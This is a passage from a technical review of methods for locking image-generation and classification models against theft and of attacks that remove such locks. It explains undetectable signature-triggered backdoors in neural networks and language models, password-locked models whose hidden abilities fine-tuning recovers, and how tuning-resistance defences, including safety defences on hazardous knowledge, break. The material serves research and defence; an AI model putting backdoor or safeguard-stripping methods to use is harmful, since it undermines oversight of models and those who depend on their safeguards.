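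The same control can hurt honest customers, because their model returns only warning images if the signing service or the connection fails. Each uncompressed 256-by-256-pixel image also adds about 197 kilobytes of traffic in each direction. JPEG compression would reduce the traffic but also alter the signatures, and Qin and colleagues do not report how much alteration the model tolerates.

### Updating a model without a new lock

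Customers often fine-tune a model for new tasks, which can break a lock by changing the weights the lock depends on. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* addresses this with AdaLoc, a lock for models that classify pictures or text. With AdaLoc, each later update changes only the weights that make up the key.

The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, selects the top 5%, and sets their weights to zero in the distributed model. An authorised user restores the missing values. To update the model, the owner trains only these values and sends out a new key. Without the key, the updated model is still missing its most influential weights.

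In one test, the researchers locked a ResNet-152 classifier trained on handwritten digits and then adapted it to other pictures. The table compares AdaLoc's accuracy with the range for three earlier weight-based locks.

| New task | AdaLoc, with key | AdaLoc, without key | Earlier locks, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.60% | 10.01% | 81.71–90.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.26% | 10.00% | 80.07–93.40% |
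| CIFAR-100 | 88.88% | 1.02% | 76.26–87.01% |

Fine-tuning had largely undone the earlier locks, but AdaLoc kept unauthorised accuracy at the level of guessing. The paper's theoretical explanation is that removing a share α of the largest weights from each of L layers multiplies the main term in an upper bound on the output's variance by at most (1 − α)ᴸ. With 5% removed from 50 layers, that is about 0.08. The experiments are stronger evidence than this bound, because a smaller variance doesn't by itself make a classifier useless. Shrinking all its outputs equally would leave the same one highest.

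The key has to be on the customer's machine whenever the model runs, so an intruder could copy it from ordinary memory. The researchers recommend keeping it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software can't read. They say this area typically has about 10 megabytes of secure memory. At two bytes per weight, a 5% key would take up around 6 megabytes for ResNet-152, which has about 60 million weights, and about 130 megabytes for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 1.3 billion.

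The paper leaves generative models to future work, along with revoking keys and preventing authorised users from pooling parts of a key. A new key can stop the holder of an old one from using the updated version of the model. But the old key still works with the unchanged weights, so anyone who has copied both can keep using the old version.

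## Would a cryptographic signature do better than a learned one?

GoodDiffusion's signatures come from a trained network, and an intruder who records enough of them might be able to train another network to imitate them. Cryptographic signatures are designed to stay hard to forge even after an attacker has seen many valid ones. A lock could check for one of these instead of a learned pattern.

### How a digital signature works

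The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message, a program computes a short string of bits, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If one bit of the message changes, the check fails.

A scheme consists of three algorithms:

(sk, vk) = Gen(n)

σ = Sign(sk, m)

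Verify(vk, m, σ) = accept or reject

Here sk is the private key, vk the public key, m the message, σ the signature, and n a number that sets the level of security. In the standard definition of security, the attacker knows vk and can have any messages they like signed. They win by producing a valid pair of message and signature that they did not receive from the signer. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker's chance of winning shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

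Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers assume that they do, and each practical scheme also depends on a particular mathematical problem being hard.

Qin and colleagues have no comparable proof for their learned signatures; their evidence is that two attacks failed. A digital signature would also withstand an attacker who captures requests, because the standard definition of security already lets the attacker collect as many signed messages as they want. A thief who reads every weight of the model would find only the public key, which does not help with signing.

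### A backdoor that opens only for a valid signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses digital signatures. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm wants to sell applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval, without the bank finding out.

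The construction starts with a simpler backdoor that has no signature. The firm divides the input's values into n groups and picks a secret bit for each, which sets whether the number of non-negative values in that group must be odd or even. The backdoor opens if every group meets its condition. A given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value per group.

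With n = 128, accidental passes would practically never happen, but the backdoor would still be easy to copy. The secret bits are in the network, and anyone who knows the groups can read them from a single input that opens the backdoor.

The full version replaces the secret bits with a signature. It treats the input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y that states the desired answer, and a space for the signature σ. The backdoored model h̃ then works as follows, where h is the original model:

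h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To open the backdoor, the firm signs w and y and writes the signature into the third part. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two properties, assuming that strongly unforgeable signatures exist. First, someone who can only query the model cannot efficiently tell the backdoored version from the original. Second, access to opened examples gives an attacker practically no help in making new ones, even if the attacker also has the model. In both cases, success would require forging a signature.

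They also point out that even someone who can read the whole model cannot efficiently find an input on which its output differs from the original's. This is the most useful property for a lock because it protects against a thief with white-box access, but only if the thief runs the model without modifying it.

### One request, from signature to picture

Reversing the backdoor gives a lock with a generator G and a warning image W:

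output = G(x) if Verify(vk, x, σ) accepts

output = W otherwise

Suppose a customer wants to restore a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, and the owner uses Ed25519, a common scheme with 512-bit signatures. A request could then go through four steps:

1. **Sign.** The customer's program sets the lowest bit of 512 agreed colour values to zero and sends the picture to the owner, who signs it with the private key.
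2. **Embed.** The program writes the signature into those 512 places.
3. **Check.** The locked model reads out the signature, sets the 512 places back to zero and verifies the signature with the public key.
4. **Generate.** If the signature is valid, the model restores the picture. Otherwise it returns the warning image.

Embedding the signature changes about 256 of the picture's 196,608 colour values, each by one brightness level. The signed picture would have a PSNR of about 77 decibels against the original, so nobody would see a difference. GoodDiffusion replaces a tenth of the input with its signature. The generator also wouldn't have to learn to refuse, so authorised users should lose almost no quality.

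Signature schemes can sign a short hash of a message, so the customer could keep the picture private by sending the owner only its hash, which is a few dozen bytes long. But the owner could then no longer watch for unusual pictures.

As with GoodDiffusion, an intruder who replayed a captured request could get only the same picture again. In a text-to-image model, the signature would have to cover the starting noise as well as the prompt. Otherwise, one signed prompt would produce any number of different pictures.

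### A version for classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a lock for image classifiers that runs a signature check beside the classifier and scrambles its answers if the check fails. With the right key, accuracy was the same as without the lock, at 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. A wrong key reduced it to 9.91% and 0.09%, about the same as guessing.

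Their protocol is weaker than the four steps above. The user submits the private key along with the pictures, and the system makes the signature, so an intruder on that machine could copy the key. The signature also covers only a small corner of the first picture in each batch. An attacker who captured a signature could presumably use it to unlock any other batch whose first picture had the same corner.

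The researchers acknowledge that their protections hold only against attackers with black-box access, who can send queries to the model but cannot see inside it or change it. They leave white-box attackers to future work, so their proofs do not cover the thief in the licence case.

### Unforgeable does not mean unremovable

A thief with the weights doesn't have to forge anything. The lock can be written as

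output = s · G(x) + (1 − s) · W

where s is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The thief can fix s at 1, or delete the check and keep G. Either way, they have the generator at full quality. The proof of unforgeability still holds, but it no longer matters.

Building the check out of neural network parts makes it less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a four-layer network that verifies one type of signature. The first layer multiplies each message bit by each signature bit, and the second combines the products and applies a sine function to do the modular arithmetic. The third tests whether each result is close enough to its target, and the fourth requires every test to succeed. They say this network looks more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

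By contrast, GoodDiffusion has no separate check to remove, but nothing proves that its signatures are hard to forge.

Combining the two advantages is difficult because a signature check produces only a yes or a no, which a thief can replace with a constant yes. To prevent this, the generator would have to depend on information supplied by the request, such as missing weights. But if every request supplied the same weights, they would be a static key, which a thief could obtain by capturing one request.

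Fine-tuning can remove a learned lock, but it would have less effect on a separate check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network in their setting can be made completely resistant to fine-tuning if the designer runs three copies side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight slightly never changes the vote, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the weights as they were. A thief who recognised the three copies could remove this protection by keeping only one.

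### What obfuscation could promise

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Ideally, having the code would be no more useful than running it. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts that Barak and colleagues proved this ideal impossible in general and cryptographers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. This weaker form guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

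In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) used this guarantee to hide a backdoor from people who can read the weights. They convert a network into a circuit of logic gates, add the backdoor, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid signature and a secret seed s*. To check the seed, the network stores PRG(s*), the output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches the seed into a random-looking string twice as long.

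The proof replaces the stored string with a truly random one, and no efficient algorithm can detect the change. If the seed has λ bits, there are only 2^λ seeds but 2^(2λ) possible strings, so almost certainly no seed produces the random string. The backdoor can then never open, so the program behaves exactly like the original model. By the guarantee above, their obfuscated versions are hard to tell apart.

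Kalavasis and colleagues hide a malicious model behind an honest one, but their theorem could also apply to a lock. The visible program would always return the warning image, and the hidden one would be the generator. A thief using any efficient algorithm could not tell this lock from an obfuscated program of the same size that contained no generator. The thief therefore could not extract a working generator, because that would reveal the difference.

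This extension of the theorem has a serious gap, because every valid request contains the same seed s*. An intruder who captures one on the customer's server learns the seed, and the proof no longer applies. Forging a signature would still be hard, but the theorem would no longer rule out removing the check.

### What obfuscation would cost

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still impractical. The obfuscated programs can be too large, as the history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* shows. In one family of methods, the program's size grew roughly as s^10.92 for a logical formula of size s, later improved to s⁵. At s⁵, a formula with 1,000 parts could become a program with about 10¹⁵ parts, whereas image generators have around a billion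 weights.

Later methods only about double the size of the original circuit, but they add a term that depends on the security level, the circuit's depth and the length of the input. This term could be enormous for pictures. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has about 1.6 million bits, so even if the term grew only with the square of the input length, it would be around 2.5 trillion.

An owner could use ordinary software obfuscation instead, which Kalavasis and colleagues suggest as a way to make their ideas practical. This might slow a thief down, but it would lack the mathematical guarantee.

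Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way, without obfuscation, to hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights. They draw the network's random starting weights from a subtly altered distribution. But the trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains one leaked example can use the backdoor on any input. The proof also covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the guarantees do not easily extend to modern networks.

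### Exact checks and altered pictures

Signature checks tolerate no errors, but programs routinely compress and resize pictures. JPEG compression would scramble the lowest bits, which hold the signature, and change the message. When Ngo and colleagues used signatures to trigger a backdoor, a single wrong pixel stopped it working. Kalavasis and colleagues mention adding noise to the input as a defence against their backdoor for the same reason. With a lock, noise would hurt only the authorised user, because an unreadable signature leads to a refusal.

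The problem is manageable in the licence case. A lock doesn't need to hide its signature, so the customer could send it as a separate file, and the picture could go straight from signing to the model without compression. The problem is harder for schemes that mark published pictures, because the mark has to survive any changes websites make to the picture.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make their backdoor less fragile. A code can repair the signature, but the signed message must also stay the same. The owner could sign a rough description of the picture, such as a 16 by 16 thumbnail of grey values, each rounded to one of a few levels. Compression would still push some values across a rounding boundary. If each of the 256 values had a 1% chance of crossing one, only about 8% of pictures would pass the check.

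Coarser rounding would let more pictures pass, but it would also make more pictures share a signature. A thief with a valid signature could then use it for any picture with the same description.

### Has anyone built one for an image generator?

No published image generator appears to have a lock based on digital signatures. Ngo and colleagues believe theirs was the first working cryptographic backdoor to run beside a neural network, and they tested it only on classifiers. Qin and colleagues cite several uses of cryptography with diffusion models, but these protect private data and do not stop someone from using a stolen model.

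Cryptographic proofs have been used in watermarking for image generators. *Reject and Report* (2026) presents Tripwire-WM, a watermark with a proof that someone without the key cannot efficiently detect it, even if they choose each prompt after seeing the earlier pictures. Like other watermarks, it does not control who can use the model.

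## Can the lock be removed instead of opened?

A thief who has the weights can fine-tune them without a key or any knowledge of how the lock works, using only ordinary examples of the task. This threatens every lock trained into a model, because the ability to make good pictures is still in the weights.

With GoodDiffusion, the thief replaces the owner's two training goals with a single one, in which plain inputs x₁ lead to the true originals x₀:

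L_thief = L(x₁ → x₀)

The network can meet this goal by treating plain inputs the way it already treats signed ones, so in principle it has little to learn. It doesn't matter whether the signature was static or changed with each input, because the thief never uses one. Training examples for a restoration model are very easy to obtain.

PersGuard's backdoor survived some fine-tuning because the model had already learned the protected pictures, which left training little to correct. A lock lacks this protection because its warning image is very far from the correct output, so the error is large and training corrects it quickly.

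### Fine-tuning GoodDiffusion

Qin and colleagues tried this attack on an I2SB bridge model that enlarges images of faces. They fine-tuned the locked model for 200 steps of 256 pairs each, and gave a randomly initialised model the same training for comparison. In the table, SSIM is multiplied by 100.

| Steps | Abuse rate, locked model | FID, locked model | FID, new model | PSNR, locked model | PSNR, new model | SSIM, locked model | SSIM, new model |
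|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 378.82 | – | 5.86 | – | 4.83 | – |
| 1 | 0% | 375.49 | 97.83 | 5.91 | 23.57 | 5.21 | 43.19 |
| 50 | 100% | 75.17 | 22.44 | 26.27 | 31.33 | 79.92 | 88.02 |
| 100 | 100% | 45.15 | 24.58 | 30.33 | 31.93 | 85.84 | 88.95 |
| 150 | 100% | 27.37 | 25.09 | 31.30 | 32.12 | 87.40 | 89.27 |
| 200 | 100% | 22.50 | 25.19 | 31.72 | 32.21 | 86.18 | 89.44 |

After 50 steps of fine-tuning, every plain request produced a picture that counted as good. After 150 steps, the thief's pictures scored better on all three measures than a paying customer's, which have an FID of 28.25, a PSNR of 30.72 and an SSIM of 86.18 with a valid signature. Fine-tuning removed the lock and repaired some of the damage the lock does to picture quality.

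The attack is quick. With the same timings and assumptions as for the surrogate signature network, 50 steps would take about 37 minutes on one RTX 3090, and 150 steps would take less than two hours.

### Would a thief do better to start from scratch?

Qin and colleagues reply that thieves may not have the resources to fine-tune the model, and that those who do would be better off training a new one, because a model trained from scratch "always performs better".

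These arguments are hard to reconcile. In the experiment, a step of fine-tuning takes as much compute as a step of training from scratch, so a thief without enough compute to fine-tune for 50 steps couldn't train from scratch for 50 steps either.

The thief in the paper's other experiments also has enough resources for fifty steps of fine-tuning. Those steps use 12,800 examples, not many more than the 10,000 pairs the researchers gave the thief for recovering a signature. They also allowed the surrogate signature network as many steps as the whole fine-tuning test, and each of those steps would have taken longer because it involved running two networks.

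The new model does not always perform better, either. At 200 steps its FID was worse than the fine-tuned model's (25.19 against 22.50). It still scored better on SSIM and PSNR, and the half-decibel gap in PSNR means the fine-tuned model had about 12% more squared error.

The main weakness of the argument is that this model was hardly worth stealing. After 50 steps, the new model had an FID of 22.44, almost the same as the 22.05 of the unprotected model, which the researchers had trained for 3,000 steps. But replacing a large commercial model takes a huge collection of pictures and a great deal of computing, and a thief without those resources might still be able to fine-tune a stolen copy. Nobody has measured how many steps it would take to unlock a model of that size.

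The experiment also doesn't show how much the hidden ability helped the thief, since the new model was ahead on most measurements. The new model may have had an easier start. A bridge model begins with the input picture, so a network that hardly changes it returns something recognisable, which would explain the 23.57 decibels after one step. The locked model first had to unlearn turning everything into a warning image. A test with only a few hundred pairs would be more informative, because a new network would probably memorise so few examples, whereas a network that could already restore faces might need no more.

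### Language models and classifiers

Research on language models gives clearer evidence that fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored these abilities without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow part of the task. If image models behave the same way, a thief who fine-tunes a restoration model on photographs of faces might unlock it for landscapes too.

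The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, when they had no demonstrations but could judge the quality of answers. This often worked, though less reliably. A thief with an image model could use a similar method to unlock it without any sharp originals, by rewarding restorations that match the input when they are shrunk or blurred again.

Non-transferable learning is a related way to restrict classifiers. The owner trains a model to work on one kind of data, the authorised domain, and to fail on another:

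L = L(authorised data) − λ · L(unauthorised data)

Because of the minus sign, larger errors on unauthorised data lower the loss, and λ sets by how much. The two domains can contain the same objects and differ only in style or in a watermark, as signed and unsigned photographs do.

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a restriction survives fine-tuning. They took a classifier trained on ten easy kinds of photograph and restricted it so that it scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10 training pictures, it reached 84.4%. An unrestricted copy reached 84.8%, and a network trained from scratch reached only 62.7%. In this test, a thief would do much better to fine-tune the stolen model than to train a new one, contrary to what Qin and colleagues expect.

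Some attacks do not need examples from the unauthorised domain. The survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) reports that the restriction survived early tests in which attackers used up to 30% of the authorised training data. A stronger attack, TransNTL, later broke it with less than 10% by slightly altering the pictures before fine-tuning on them. Hong and colleagues also built a benchmark of 15 attacks and found that existing methods, including SOPHON, did not resist them well enough. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) reports better resistance from removing parts of the network, but its tests were also on classifiers.

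Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, altered the input pictures instead of the model's weights. They trained one network to make unauthorised pictures look authorised, while a second tried to tell the disguised pictures from real authorised ones. A third tried to reconstruct the original from each disguised picture, which penalised disguises that destroyed the content. With 1% of the authorised data, the attack raised accuracy on unauthorised pictures by up to 55.7 percentage points.

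The attack doesn't need both the signed and plain versions of a picture, so an intruder who found signed photographs on a customer's server, but not their plain versions, could try it against GoodDiffusion. This would be harder than attacking a classifier, because a disguise for a classifier only has to keep the object recognisable, while a restoration model also needs the fine detail.

Gao and colleagues argue that ModelLock, their lock for recognition models, resists fine-tuning unless the thief has the owner's private training data. Needing that data may be a real obstacle if it consists of something like X-rays with diagnoses, but it is a much smaller one for image restoration, where the thief can make training pairs from public photographs.

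### Copying the model through its outputs

A dishonest customer can avoid the lock altogether by training on what authorised requests return. Each request gives the customer a plain input x and a good output y. The customer then trains a network of their own, or the locked model itself, to minimise

L(x → y)

This form of model extraction is called distillation. A defence against fine-tuning can't prevent it if the customer trains a separate network.

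Distillation is most useful when the thief has no other source of correct outputs. For example, old photographs may have damage that is hard to imitate on clean ones, and a text-to-image model may produce a style found nowhere else. But the copy will also tend to learn the authorised model's mistakes.

Qin and colleagues did not test distillation, but their timings suggest how long it would take. Computing the signatures would take only minutes. If each restoration took 100 steps, the customer would need about 21 hours on one RTX 3090 to produce 12,800 outputs.

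### Simulating the thief during training

Several research groups have tried to make models resist fine-tuning, though nobody appears to have combined such a defence with an authorisation lock on an image generator. SOPHON, which Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024, simulates the attack during training. In each round, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the forbidden task for up to 50 steps and measures how well the copy performs. It then adjusts the real model to make the same fine-tuning less effective. Rounds of ordinary training in between preserve performance on the permitted task.

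Simply maximising the error on the forbidden task makes training unstable, because the gradient grows along with the error. For diffusion models, Deng and colleagues instead minimise

average of ‖f(xₜ, t)‖²

where f is the network's noise prediction for a forbidden picture. This teaches the network to predict no noise at all, so it removes none, and the gradient shrinks as training gets closer to that goal.

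They tested this on a diffusion model trained on small photographs of objects, aiming to stop others from adapting it to faces. After 20 passes through the face data, the protected model's error on faces was 0.705, against 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The protected model's error on the original photographs rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. But its error on faces had been 0.750 after 15 passes and was still falling when the test stopped.

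Longer training with a different optimiser broke the defence on a classifier. Accuracy on the forbidden task stayed near 10 to 15% with the researchers' default optimiser, Momentum. After 30 more passes, it reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch. This took about ten times as much training as a new model needed. The researchers report no such test on the diffusion model, which they apparently fine-tuned only with Momentum.

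SOPHON would be difficult to apply to a lock. Its tests used different pictures for the permitted and forbidden tasks, such as objects and faces. A locked restoration model has to restore a signed photograph but be unable to learn to restore the same photograph unsigned.

### Making the weights hard to adjust

Spectral deformation slows all further training of a model. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented the method and early results in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* at an ICML workshop in 2025. They call it a lock, but it hinders only training, so anyone can still run the model.

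Suppose one part of a network multiplies its input by 2. The owner replaces this with two multiplications, by 20,000 and then by 0.0001, which give the same result for every input. But if a training step changes the second number by 0.001, the product jumps from 2 to 22, whereas the same change to the original weight would have made it 2.001. To avoid wrecking the model, the thief has to take training steps so small that the model learns almost nothing.

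In a real network, the owner multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a factor α and adds a layer that cancels the change. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after another method had removed its ability to generate nudity. The table shows how many of 205 pictures contained nudity. IMMA is an earlier defence against fine-tuning.

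| Model | Pictures with nudity |
|---|---|
| Original | 205 |
| Nudity removed | 32 |
| Nudity removed, then fine-tuned | 119 |
| Same, protected by IMMA | 62 |
| Same, protected by spectral deformation | 0 |

The researchers count a collapsed model as a successful defence, so the zero doesn't mean that the fine-tuned model still made good pictures. A collapsed model would suit the owner, but the thief could go back to the stolen copy and try again.

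They also tested ten earlier defences on language models, and all ten failed when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was varied. One of them, TAR, looked strong at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where accuracy on a test of hazardous biological knowledge rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At a rate five times higher, accuracy reached 60.9% in about 126 steps.

But a thief who understands spectral deformation can undo it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the thief can merge each enlarged layer with the layer that cancels it, just as multiplying 20,000 by 0.0001 gives back 2. This removes the protection without any training, as deleting PCDiff's added modules does.

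An owner might disguise the layers, but Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack still works. If the largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by splitting each layer into k layers. With k = 3, a value of a million becomes 100. In a test on a language model with one deformed layer, two extra layers were enough to undo a factor of a million, and three were enough for a billion. When the researchers deformed every layer of a small model by a factor of ten million, the attacker needed about ten times as many parameters, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They conclude that such methods can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but offer little protection against other attackers.

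An owner could apply spectral deformation to a finished lock, since it doesn't change how the model responds to signed or plain inputs. But for the same reason, it wouldn't make a signature harder to recover by optimisation. Customers would also be unable to fine-tune the model for their own work.

### Keeping part of the training secret

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes private-mask pre-training, which lets a model's owner decide who can fine-tune it effectively. Early in training, the method selects the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. It then trains only those and leaves the rest frozen at their random starting values. The owner publishes all the weights but keeps secret the mask, which is the list of trained weights. A customer with the mask can fine-tune the same 70%. Anyone else has to adjust all the weights, which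 disturbs the frozen ones that the trained ones depend on.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a language model with about 1.1 billion parameters on four tests of understanding text. The last two columns give the accuracy for people who fine-tune all the weights.

| Test | Masked model before fine-tuning | Ordinary model after fine-tuning | Masked model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
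| SST-2 | 50.80 | 83.14 | 76.03 |
| QNLI | 50.72 | 79.37 | 63.75 |
| MNLI | 32.81 | 71.17 | 59.52 |
| RTE | 53.79 | 54.15 | 46.57 |

The method weakened fine-tuning but did not stop it. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, a person without the mask could still raise accuracy by 25 points through fine-tuning. The evidence that masking preserves the original model's abilities is also weak, because before fine-tuning both models scored about what guessing would achieve on this test (50.69% for the ordinary model and 50.80% for the masked one).

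Wang and colleagues argue that a thief could not identify the trained weights, because the gradients of trained and frozen weights overlap in size. But their comparison leaves out gradients close to zero, most of which they say belong to frozen weights. A thief could therefore start by looking for weights with almost no gradient. The frozen weights also keep their random starting values, so a thief who guessed the random seed and the procedure that generated those values could recompute them and see which weights had never changed.

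The paper covers neither attack, and its experiments include no image models. To protect an image generator this way, an owner would have to train it with the mask from the beginning, before adding the lock. Training the lock would then have to leave the frozen weights unchanged, and a thief might need only a small adjustment to remove the lock from a model that could already restore pictures.
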